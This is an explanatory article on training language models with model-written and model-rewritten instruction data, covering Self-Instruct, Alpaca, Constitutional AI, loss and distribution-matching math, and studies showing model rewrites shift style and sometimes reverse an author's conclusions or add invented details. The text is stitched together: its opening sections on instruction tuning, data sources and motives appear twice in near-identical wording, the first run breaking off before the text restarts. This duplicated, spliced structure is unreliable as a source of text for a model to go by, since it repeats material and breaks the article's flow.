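# Instruction tuning on model-written answers and the drift toward the rewriter's style

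## How models come to be trained on text that models wrote

Instruction tuning is the stage of training that teaches a language model to answer requests rather than just continue text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer requests. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book, gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A pretrained model may follow it with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since it is only extending a pattern. After instruction tuning, the model replies that the capital is Paris.

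Developers get this behaviour by collecting pairs of requests and good answers and continuing the training on those pairs, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but developers usually mask the request so that only the tokens of the answer count toward the error. The model is therefore trained to write answers rather than requests, and what it is trained to write depends on who wrote those answers.

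At first, people wrote the answers used for instruction tuning. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, about 10,000 human-written examples were enough for state-of-the-art results soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but large synthetic datasets, which language models write wholly or in part, now work best on most tasks. Lambert judges that synthetic data has "largely won" for instruction data because strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. People still have a larger role in other stages, such as comparing answers and building the tests that measure progress.

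### Where the answers come from

A model can write an answer from the request alone. The model that writes the answers is then usually called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used one model, OpenAI's GPT-3, in both roles, which is known as self-distillation. They wrote 175 tasks themselves. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight tasks, six of their own and two that GPT-3 had produced earlier, and had it write new ones. They discarded any instruction that overlapped too much with an existing one and had GPT-3 complete the rest, which gave them 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples.

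When one author checked a sample of 200 examples, only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable answers. Yet training on the examples raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks that measures overlap with reference answers. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained using private user data and human annotation, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues point out that many of the wrong answers were still partly right or in the correct format, which suggests that much of what GPT-3 learned was the form of an answer. They also worried that training a model on its own output might amplify its social biases.

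A few months later, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) used a separate, stronger model as the teacher. For *Alpaca*, they paid under $500 for 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then spent less than $100 training Meta's small 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them. Five of the authors compared the two models' answers blind, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89. The group also noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, an unintended trait they traced to the short answers text-davinci-003 wrote.

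Alpaca's training set held roughly 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of model-written reasoning, holds about 10 billion.

Rewriting is the more cautious option, because the model only has to improve an existing answer. *Self-Instruct* and *Alpaca* had shown that the teacher model's preferences decide how the answers look. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) tried to return that control to people by using formats written by hand for 46 kinds of task, from emails to maths puzzles. ChatGPT received the request, the existing answer and the matching format, plus search results where the task depended on facts, and rewrote the answer. Some kinds of task, including poems and stories, were left alone on the grounds that no standard format suits them.

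The amount of rewriting varied by dataset. If an answer counts as rewritten when the edits exceed a fifth of its length, ChatGPT rewrote 15.9% of one human-written set and 29.9% of the Alpaca data, which already carried the habits of another OpenAI model. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the researchers had every solution rewritten, and the average length rose from 131 tokens to 328. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on the new solutions solved 56.63% of the test problems, up from 46.77% with the original solutions, even though the training set contained no new problems. Further tests suggest that the orderly layout contributed more to the gain than the added length did.

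One of their results bears directly on drift. They trained models on versions of the Alpaca data with different shares of rewritten answers. The full version had 29.9% of its answers in the new format, but a version with only 5% produced 67% of the same improvement on general chat tests. A student model can evidently pick up a format from a small part of its data, so a habit, wanted or not, need not be common in the data to have an effect.

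The AI company Anthropic had meanwhile set a model to revising its own answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted an assistant that turns down harmful requests, and wanted it without paying people to label harmful answers. They started from a model trained only to be helpful and put it through a cycle:

1. The model answers a request that invites harm. For a user who wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app (an imaginary one).
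2. A standard instruction tells the model to point out what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It writes that breaking in invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
3. Another instruction tells it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new version advises against the idea and mentions legal trouble.
4. The researchers join the new answer to the original request and leave out everything in between.

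The result looks like any other request and answer, so the cycle can be repeated. Bai and colleagues ran it four times for each of 182,831 requests, each time drawing at random one of the 16 written principles that make up the "constitution" to set which kinds of harm to look for. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the requests and a model had written the rest. The researchers then finetuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with the helpful model's ordinary answers to 135,296 other requests to keep it useful. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

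Harmlessness scores, which came from a model trained to predict human judgements, rose with every revision, while scores for helpfulness alone fell. Part of that fall was intended, since an answer that declines to help with a break-in is less helpful to the person who asked. The scores do not show how much of the rest was a general loss of usefulness. A developer cannot learn everything the revisions changed by reading the critiques either, because the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when told to revise without them.

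Self-revision, in use by 2022, is still part of how Anthropic trains Claude, its family of chat models, according to Fortune (2026). When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to construct many kinds of synthetic training data, including conversations, responses in line with the document's values, and rankings of possible responses. The company can use all of these to train future versions of Claude, so later models can learn from text that earlier ones wrote.

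### Why developers do it

The obvious reason to train on model-written text is that it is cheaper. Lambert's course notes, *Lecture 7*, put the price of a single human judgement between answers at $1 to $10 or more, and that of an AI judgement at under one cent. Those prices are for choosing between answers, but writing an answer takes a person longer, so the gap for writing is unlikely to be smaller. Models are also faster, and a team that can remake its training set overnight can try many more ideas.

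A less obvious reason to train on model-written text is its consistency, which is also more important for what follows. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) prepared several sets of answers to coding questions from Stack Exchange: the human originals, a chat model's rewrites that kept the meaning, and answers the chat model wrote without seeing the originals. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter coding model on each set. The table gives the results for two of the chat models they used. The spread column shows how much a measure of vocabulary variety differs from answer to answer, so a low number means the answers resemble one another.

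| Training answers | Spread in vocabulary variety | Correctness, as GPT-4 rated it | Student's coding tasks solved at first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 24.2 | 3.70 | 26.6% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.2 | 3.70 | 29.8% |
| Written from scratch by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.1 | 3.45 | 31.0% |
| Rewritten by Llama 2 13B | 7.5 | 2.68 | 26.6% |
| Written from scratch by Llama 2 13B | 8.9 | 1.70 | 26.4% |

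GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrites were no more correct than the originals, but the student trained on them still did about three points better. Li and colleagues attribute this to the rewrites' uniform style, which left the student less to sort out than the originals, written by many people in many styles. I would treat this explanation as tentative, since text from a chat model may also be easier for another model to learn for other reasons.

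## How models come to be trained on text that models wrote

Instruction tuning is the stage of training that makes a language model answer requests rather than just continue text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to answer. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book, gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A pretrained model may extend the pattern with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. After instruction tuning, the model replies that the capital is Paris.

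Developers get this behaviour by collecting pairs of requests and good answers and continuing to train the model on them, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but developers usually mask the request so that only the answer's tokens count toward the error. The model is therefore trained to write answers rather than requests, and what it learns depends on who wrote those answers.

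At first, people wrote the answers used for instruction tuning. Soon after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, about 10,000 human-written examples were enough for state-of-the-art results, according to RLHF Book, but large datasets of synthetic data, text written wholly or partly by a language model, now work best on most tasks. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judges that synthetic data has "largely won" for instruction tuning because strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. People have a larger role in other stages, such as comparing answers and building the tests that measure progress.

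### Where the answers come from

A model can write an answer from the request alone. The model that writes the answers is then usually called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 in both roles, which makes their method a form of self-distillation. They wrote 175 tasks themselves, then repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight tasks, six of their own and two it had produced earlier, and had it write new ones. They discarded any instruction that overlapped too much with an existing one and had GPT-3 write worked examples for the rest. The final dataset had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples.

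One author checked a sample of 200 examples and found that only 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. Yet after training on such examples, GPT-3's score rose from 6.8 to 39.9 on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks that measures overlap with reference answers. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with private user data and human annotation, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues point out that most of the faulty examples were still partly right or in the correct format, which suggests that much of what GPT-3 learned was the form of an answer. They also worried that training a model on its own output might amplify its social biases.

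A few months later, a Stanford group used a separate, stronger model as the teacher. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, paid under $500 for 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and used them to train a small Meta model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, for less than $100. Five of the authors then compared the two models' answers blind, preferring Alpaca's in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89. The group also noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, an unintended trait they traced to text-davinci-003's short answers.

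Alpaca's training set held roughly 10 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of model-written reasoning, holds about 10 billion by Lambert's count.

Rewriting is more cautious than writing from scratch, because the model only has to improve an existing answer. When a teacher model writes from scratch, it also determines the format of the answers, and *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) tried to return that choice to people. The paper used a human-written format for each of 46 kinds of task, from emails to maths puzzles. ChatGPT was given the request, the existing answer and the matching format, plus search results where the task depended on facts, and rewrote the answer. The paper left some kinds of task alone, including poems and stories, on the ground that no standard format suits them.

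ChatGPT rewrote 15.9% of the answers in one human-written dataset and 29.9% of those in Alpaca, where an answer counts as rewritten if the edits exceed a fifth of its length. The Alpaca data then carried the habits of two OpenAI models, the one that wrote the answers and the one that rewrote them. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the researchers had every solution rewritten, which raised the average length from 131 tokens to 328. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on the new solutions got 56.63% of the test problems right instead of 46.77%, although no new problems had been added. Further tests suggest that the orderly layout contributed more to this gain than the added length.

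They trained models on versions of the Alpaca data with different shares of rewritten answers. With 5% of the answers in the new format, the model got 67% of the improvement on general chat tests that it got with the full version, which had 29.9%. A student model can evidently pick up a format from a small part of its data. This is useful when someone wants the format, but it also means that a habit can have an effect without being common in the data.

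The AI company Anthropic had by then set a model to revising its own answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted an assistant that turns down harmful requests, and wanted it without paying people to label harmful answers. They started from a model that had learned only to be helpful and put it through a cycle:

1. The model answers a request that invites harm. For a user who wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app (an imaginary one).
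2. A standard instruction tells the model to point out what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It writes that breaking in invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
3. Another instruction tells it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new version advises against the idea and mentions legal trouble.
4. The researchers join the new answer to the original request and leave out everything in between.

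The result looks like any other request and answer, so the cycle can start again. Bai and colleagues ran it four times for each of 182,831 requests. Each time, they randomly drew one of the 16 written principles that make up the "constitution" to set which kinds of harm to look for. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the requests and a model wrote the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with the helpful model's ordinary answers to 135,296 other requests to keep it useful. A stage of reinforcement learning followed.

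Harmlessness scores, which came from a model trained to predict human judgements, rose with every revision, while scores that measured only helpfulness fell. Part of that fall was intended, since an answer that declines to help with a break-in is less helpful to the person who asked. The scores don't show how much of the rest was a general loss of usefulness. A developer couldn't learn everything the revisions changed from the critiques either, because on inspection these were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised about as well without them.

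Fortune (2026) describes self-revision as part of how Anthropic trains Claude, its family of chat models. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to construct many kinds of synthetic training data, including conversations, responses in line with the document's values, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can use all of these to train future versions of Claude, so a later model may learn from text that an earlier one wrote.

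### Why developers do it

The obvious reason to train on model-written text is that it is cheaper. In *Lecture 7*, a set of course notes, Lambert puts the price of a single human judgement between answers at $1 to $10 or more, and that of an AI judgement at under one cent. Writing an answer takes a person longer than judging one, so the price gap for writing is unlikely to be small. Models are also faster, and a team that can remake its training set quickly can try many more ideas.

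Consistency is less obvious and matters more for drift. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) took coding questions from Stack Exchange and prepared several sets of answers: the human originals, versions that a chat model had rewritten while keeping the meaning, and answers it wrote without seeing the original. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter coding model on each set. The table gives the results for two of the three chat models they used. The spread column shows how much a measure of vocabulary variety differs from answer to answer, so a low number means the answers resemble one another.

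| Training answers | Spread in vocabulary variety | Correctness, as GPT-4 rated it | Student's coding tasks solved at first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 24.2 | 3.70 | 26.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrites | 8.2 | 3.70 | 29.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's own answers | 8.1 | 3.45 | 31.0% |
| Llama 2 13B's rewrites | 7.5 | 2.68 | 26.6% |
| Llama 2 13B's own answers | 8.9 | 1.70 | 26.4% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrites were no more correct than the originals, but the student trained on them still scored about three points higher. Li and colleagues attribute this to uniformity, because the originals came from many people with different styles and a single style is easier for a student to learn. That is plausible, though text from a chat model may also be easier for another model to learn for reasons unrelated to uniformity. The weaker Llama 2 model's rewrites were just as uniform but introduced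 mistakes, and the gain disappeared.

Developers also want to choose a model's values directly. Tens of thousands of human judgements reflect some set of values, but nobody can tell what it is by reading them, whereas a list of 16 principles fits on a page. Bai and colleagues give this as a motive, along with being able to change the aim without collecting new human labels. In a recent variant, described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), developers trained a separate "alignment teacher" to align the final model with safety, accuracy, instruction-following and helpfulness.

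Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from early debates over judgements between answers, which is that human data has much noise and little bias, while the reverse is true of synthetic data. The rule seems to apply to written answers too. A thousand human writers have different quirks, few of which recur often enough to affect the trained model, whereas a single rewriter repeats the same quirks many times.

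### What the training loss rewards

Why a recurring quirk gets through follows from the quantity that training reduces, the loss. Write $x$ for a request, $y$ for an answer and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that answer. The loss is the average, over the dataset $D$, of minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

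An answer with probability 1 has zero loss, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. An answer is a string of tokens, so its log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. This sum gives tokens for commas and headings the same weight as tokens that state facts.

Minimising this average amounts to copying the distribution of the data. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, write the loss as

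$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_D(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right] + H_D(Y\mid X)$$

where $p_D(y\mid x)$ is how often answer $y$ occurs among the dataset's answers to $x$. The last term, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the answers remain even to somebody who knows those frequencies exactly. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence: the extra surprise, on average, of somebody who expects answers at the model's probabilities when they in fact arrive at the data's. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The derivation takes one step. Rewrite $-\log p_\theta$ as $\log(p_D/p_\theta) - \log p_D$ and average the two parts separately, which gives the divergence and the entropy. Training cannot alter the entropy, which depends on the data alone, so all it can do is shrink the divergence.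 If a teacher wrote the answers, the student's target is the teacher's distribution.

The divergence is an average over the training data, so it heavily penalizes a student that gives little probability to anything the teacher often writes. The student therefore cannot reach the minimum by learning only the teacher's good habits. In practice training stops well short of the minimum, because datasets are finite, often with a single answer to each request, and developers make only a few passes over them. The identity shows that training pulls the student toward the teacher, but it doesn't determine how far a given student moves.

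### A rewriter between the human and the student

Now let $h(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a human writer gives answer $y$, and $R(y'\mid x,y)$ the probability that a rewriter turns $y$ into $y'$. The student never sees $y$. Its target is

$$q(y'\mid x) = \sum_y h(y\mid x)\,R(y'\mid x,y)$$

which adds up all the human answers that could have led to $y'$. If the rewriter copies its input, $q$ is just $h$. If it ignores its input, $q$ is the rewriter's own distribution, and the case is the same as Alpaca's. For Constitutional AI, the helpful model's first draft takes the place of $h$, and $R$ acts up to four times in a row.

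Suppose that 30% of the human answers to some kind of request contain an error and that none ends with a summary. A developer asks a rewriter to fix errors and do nothing else. It fixes them all, but it also adds a closing summary to 40% of the answers, regardless of whether they contained an error. A student that matches the rewritten answers it was trained on will make no errors and end 40% of its answers with a summary.

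Suppose answers differ only in whether they contain errors and whether they include a summary, and loss is measured with natural logarithms. A student that matches the training answers' use of summaries but still makes errors 30% of the time has a loss 0.36 above the minimum. A student that makes no errors but adds a summary to only 5% of its answers has a loss 0.56 above the minimum. In this example, learning to add summaries, which nobody asked for, reduces the loss more than learning to avoid errors.

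The formula doesn't distinguish the wanted correction from the unwanted summary. *LLM See, LLM Do* (Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about teachers in general. Developers choose a teacher because they expect its answers to be better, but the training objective is "agnostic" to how that superiority shows up in the data. Developers therefore have to separate the two themselves, by rewording the rewriter's instructions or filtering its output. *Reformatted Alignment* used filters that restored the original answer when a rewrite was less than half as long or when code had appeared or disappeared in a coding task. Such filters catch only the faults that someone anticipated, and a tidy closing summary would pass both of these.

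### Measuring a shift

Much of the evidence on drift uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For an answer of $T$ tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{T}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from ten equally likely ones. Low perplexity means that the text is close to what the model would write itself. Perplexity is the exponential of the average training loss per token, so an answer with low perplexity for the student has a low loss from the start and leaves the student little to learn. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, and it doesn't separate wording from substance, so either an unusual fact or unusual wording can raise it.

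That mixture matters because people may mean different things by "drift". A shift in style is a change in wording, length, layout or tone, and simple counts are enough to detect it. The narrow spread in vocabulary among GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrites is one example.

Rewriting can change an answer's content even when the rewriter is told to keep the meaning. Li and colleagues gave their rewriters that instruction, then removed the rewrites that differed too much from the originals in how surprising they were, given the request. Their coding set shrank from 10,000 examples to 944, and a set of general questions from 1,000 to 407. New wording alone can change such measures, so the number of examples removed doesn't show how many changed in meaning. The fall in correctness among Llama 2 13B's rewrites, from 3.70 to 2.68, is harder to attribute to wording alone.

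Whether a shift grows when developers repeat the process can depend on which text each round rewrites. Such growth is behind the fear of model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over rounds of training on model output. Suppose that no human answer has a closing summary, and that each newly trained model becomes the next rewriter, adding a summary to 40% of the answers that lack one and never removing any. If every round starts from the human answers, the share with a summary stays at 40%. If every round rewrites the previous round's output, the share is 40% after one round, 64% after two and 78% after three.

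## What language models change when they rewrite human text

Researchers can measure how close current models come to fixing only the errors in human text by asking a model to revise the text and comparing the two versions. This requires no training. Most of these researchers are interested in writing assistants, so they have used essays, personal stories and abstracts of scientific papers rather than answers from a training set. Their results show what a student model would be given to copy, but not how much of it the student would learn.

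### Student essays

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) compared language models' rewrites with the human writers' own revisions of the same texts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each drafted an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars, then revised it after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the drafts, with and without the expert's comments, to OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku. They asked the models for a general revision, a "minimal" edit, a revision for grammar, a completion and an expansion.

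The researchers then ran each text through an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar embeddings. An essay's embedding gives its position in a space, and revising the essay changes that position. The students' revisions moved their essays a short distance in various directions. All three models moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, into a region that no student's essay occupied. GPT-5 mini moved them furthest and Claude Haiku least.

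Abdulhai and colleagues report that this happened even with minimal edits and grammar edits, but their prompts make that less surprising. The "minimal" prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is a request for a rewrite. The grammar prompt didn't forbid other changes, but it had a much smaller effect. Measured with one encoder, Gemini Flash and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by about 0.04 and 0.05 when revising for grammar, and by at least 0.24 under the "minimal" prompt.

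Grammar revisions also moved the essays further when the model received the expert's comments. Measured with another encoder, the shift was 0.010 to 0.013 without the comments, but 0.033 for Gemini Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini with them. The comments covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model asked to fix the grammar while also receiving them had two conflicting tasks. Developers who want only errors fixed can apparently get fairly close by asking for only that.

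Abdulhai and colleagues also compared students' and models' revisions without an encoder, by measuring how much word frequencies changed between the original and revised texts. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word frequencies differ more. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5 mini's exceeded 0.7.

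The models' general revisions had 57% to 90% more adjectives than the drafts and roughly 40% to 60% fewer pronouns, as impersonal argument replaced personal experience. They also had 37% to 54% more positive emotional words and 24% to 38% more negative ones. The students typically changed each category by less than 5%. The emotion figures come from a fixed word list that ignores context, so they measure vocabulary rather than the effect on a reader.

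### A conclusion that changed

One essay opens with an accident on the night of the author's roommate's twenty-first birthday, when a group of her friends swerved into a tree on a slippery road and were badly hurt. The draft then weighs self-driving cars, noting that computers don't get distracted but can fail, and that the cars would help disabled people. At the end the author is wary of the cars, enjoys driving and would not buy one.

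The student revised the draft into an argument against self-driving cars, saying that they make travellers less attentive, eliminate jobs and are vulnerable to bad weather. GPT-5 mini's general revision instead concluded in support of "the continued development and careful integration" of the technology, and turned the author's wariness into a reason not to buy a self-driving car yet.

Both revisions add a thesis that the draft lacked. The student knew which position to take, but the model had only the text to work from, and its revision cautiously supports self-driving cars. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models' revisions tended to converge on support for self-driving cars.

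GPT-5 mini also added details that weren't in the draft, which would be new errors in a training answer. The draft mentions a slippery road, and the general revision lists impaired judgement and a lapse of attention as further causes of the crash. In the expanded version, the author remembers everyone laughing and in a rush during the trip, although the author wasn't in the car.

A grammar revision can reverse a claim within one sentence. Another student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for them. In Claude Haiku's version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which no longer supports the student's conclusion.

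Some revisions kept the author's position. A firmly sceptical essay stayed sceptical in all five of GPT-5 mini's revisions, and the "minimal" and grammar versions of the accident essay kept the author's wariness. The evidence for changed conclusions consists of individual examples, which show that revision can change a conclusion but not how often it does.

Abdulhai and colleagues give a number for changed positions, but it comes from a separate experiment and is easy to misread. They asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without a model, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 had the model write little or none of their text, and the other 27 were heavy users. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

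The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who had no model. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the essays written without a model were neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 68%. It doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. Participants chose how much to use the model, so heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without a model did, but were about as satisfied with them. Because GPT-4o mini wrote much of the heavy users' text, this result bears more on answers that a model writes from scratch than on rewrites.

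### Personal stories

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) tests style more broadly, using 300 personal stories that average 244 words and come from sources including Reddit posts and oral history transcripts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, making 2,700 rewrites. One prompt asked for an improvement that preserved the meaning, another for an improvement that preserved the author's voice and emotional tone, and the third simply for a rewrite. The study compares the stories and rewrites on 13 markers of style, such as word length, commas and contractions. Scholars use most of these markers to tell authors or kinds of writing apart.

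Van Nuenen reports effect sizes to put the markers on one scale. The effect size used here, Cohen's $d$, is the average change in a marker divided by a standard deviation, which for most markers describes how much texts ordinarily differ from one another. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

When prompted to improve a story while preserving its meaning, all three models shifted all 13 markers in the same direction. Averaged across the models, first-person pronouns fell by 9% and contractions by 31%, while words became longer and vocabulary more varied. Commas rose from about 8 to 13 per story. About a quarter of the original stories contained a dash, compared with nearly three quarters of the rewrites.

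The table gives the average effect size over the 13 markers, ignoring direction.

| Model | Improve, keep the meaning | Rewrite | Improve, keep the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |
| Average | 1.11 | 1.16 | 0.76 |

The word "improve" evidently didn't cause the changes, since a plain request to rewrite had about the same effect. Asking for the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%, but it was still nearly large. The overall direction of the changes stayed the same, except that for GPT-5.4 and Claude, contractions became slightly more common instead of rarer, and sentences became shorter instead of longer.

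Asking the models to keep the author's voice also limited what they added more than what they removed. It shrank the changes in emotion words and word length by about 55%, but the losses of first-person pronouns and function words (words like "the" and "of") by only 10% to 15%. Sometimes the request made the rewrite worse. One narrator plainly describes messaging a stranger who had changed their username to "disgusting trash". Claude, asked to keep the narrator's voice, added "Something inside me shifted" and later "Maybe especially strangers."

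Rewriting changes the tone of casual text more than that of formal text. Contractions fell sharply in transcripts of speech (an effect size of 1.15), less in Reddit posts (0.53) and hardly at all in more formal written recollections (0.11). Human-written training answers are often fairly formal already, so a rewriter would presumably change their tone less than it changed these stories, while casual forum answers would lose more of their original tone.

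### The same direction across companies

The models in both studies come from competing companies, yet they change text in the same direction. A developer who uses several rewriters could dilute the quirks of each one, but not the changes they all make.

The shared direction also appears in another kind of text and in smaller models. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to guess a writer's native language from a scientific abstract, choosing from eight groups that counted British and American English separately. The researchers inferred the correct labels from writers' names and affiliations. GPT-4o and two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, then rewrote the abstracts under prompts ranging from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency.

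All three made the authors' backgrounds harder to detect. Among abstracts from 2015 or earlier, one classifier recognised 56% of the British ones before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11% afterwards. For American ones, the rate rose from 70% to 77%. The classifier also labelled more of the rewritten abstracts as Korean, so they did not all come to look American. Utami and Sasano call the loss an upper bound for academic writing, where authors use models selectively. A developer who puts a whole dataset through a rewriter would be closer to that bound.

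Rewriting also makes texts more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, studied more than 880,000 texts and found that rewriting reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%, depending on the dataset and model. In van Nuenen's study, a program using style alone correctly matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites to their originals, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Random guessing would match 0.3%. Van Nuenen also found that although each story's vocabulary became more varied, its wording became more predictable, with lower perplexity when measured with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

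GPT-3.5 Turbo's rewrites of coding answers showed a similar narrowing, and Li and colleagues thought this uniformity was why the student model trained on them scored better. Rewritten text may therefore be good training data partly because it loses individual voice, a loss that troubles people who study writing.

Nobody has established why the models agree. Van Nuenen's design cannot separate the effects of pretraining text from those of instruction tuning or later stages. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may favour text that persuades most people, which would fit the increase in both emotional and analytical language.

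### Whether the meaning survives

Van Nuenen concludes that the rewrites changed form much more than content, while Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models alter what a text argues. Van Nuenen's evidence is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a story and its rewrite. For embeddings $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

which equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. GPT-5.4's rewrites averaged 0.90, Claude's 0.85 and Gemini's 0.84. Two unrelated stories scored 0.22 on average, so the rewrites clearly stayed on topic.

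A similarity of 0.85 still allows a good deal of movement. If the embeddings are scaled to length 1, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos(u,v))}$, which is 0.55 for a similarity of 0.85 and 1.25 for a similarity of 0.22. On that scale, a rewrite by Claude is 44% as far from its original as an unrelated story is. Abdulhai and colleagues, who used the same encoder for some of their measurements, called the shifts large because they compared them with the students' own revisions, which stayed much closer to the originals.

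Cosine similarity also doesn't show the direction of a change. If 300 rewrites all changed the text in the same direction, their average score could be the same as that of 300 rewrites that changed it in different directions. A student model would learn much more from the shared change, since it recurs throughout the data.

A score for a whole text is also a poor test of any single claim. "The benefits outweigh the risks" and "the risks outweigh the benefits" contain the same words. Two essays that differ only in that sentence will tend to get similar embeddings, although they reach opposite conclusions. New wording can also change an embedding when the argument stays the same, and this affects Abdulhai and colleagues' measurements. Their strongest evidence that meaning changed therefore comes from comparing the essays before and after rewriting.

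Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of text. A single clause can reverse the thesis of an opinion piece, whereas a story about a break-up has no thesis. Even so, the stories changed in ways a reader might consider changes of meaning. Under the prompt to preserve meaning, words such as "because" became less common (an effect size of 0.47), while abstract nouns such as "realization" became more common (0.58). Narrators also spent more time looking back on events with hindsight (0.49). They explained less of their reasoning and sounded more as if they had already come to terms with what happened. A developer who accepts rewrites based on a similarity score could miss these changes, as well as a reversed conclusion.

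### When people edit a model's draft

Developers could ask people to correct the model's style afterwards. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. Their 81 participants worked on texts in which they cared about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows and apology letters. They wrote some of the texts alone. For others, they supplied the details, OpenAI's o4-mini drafted about 150 words, and they spent at least two minutes editing the draft into their own style.

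Baumler and colleagues measured style with an encoder trained to place texts by the same author close together. Editing moved the drafts closer to the participants' unassisted writing (effect size 0.55) and further from the model's (0.41). The edited texts were still much closer to the model's style than to the participants' own (effect size 1.43 for the difference). Each edited text also resembled other participants' edited texts more than it resembled the same person's unassisted writing. People made different edits, but they left largely the same parts of the model's style unchanged.

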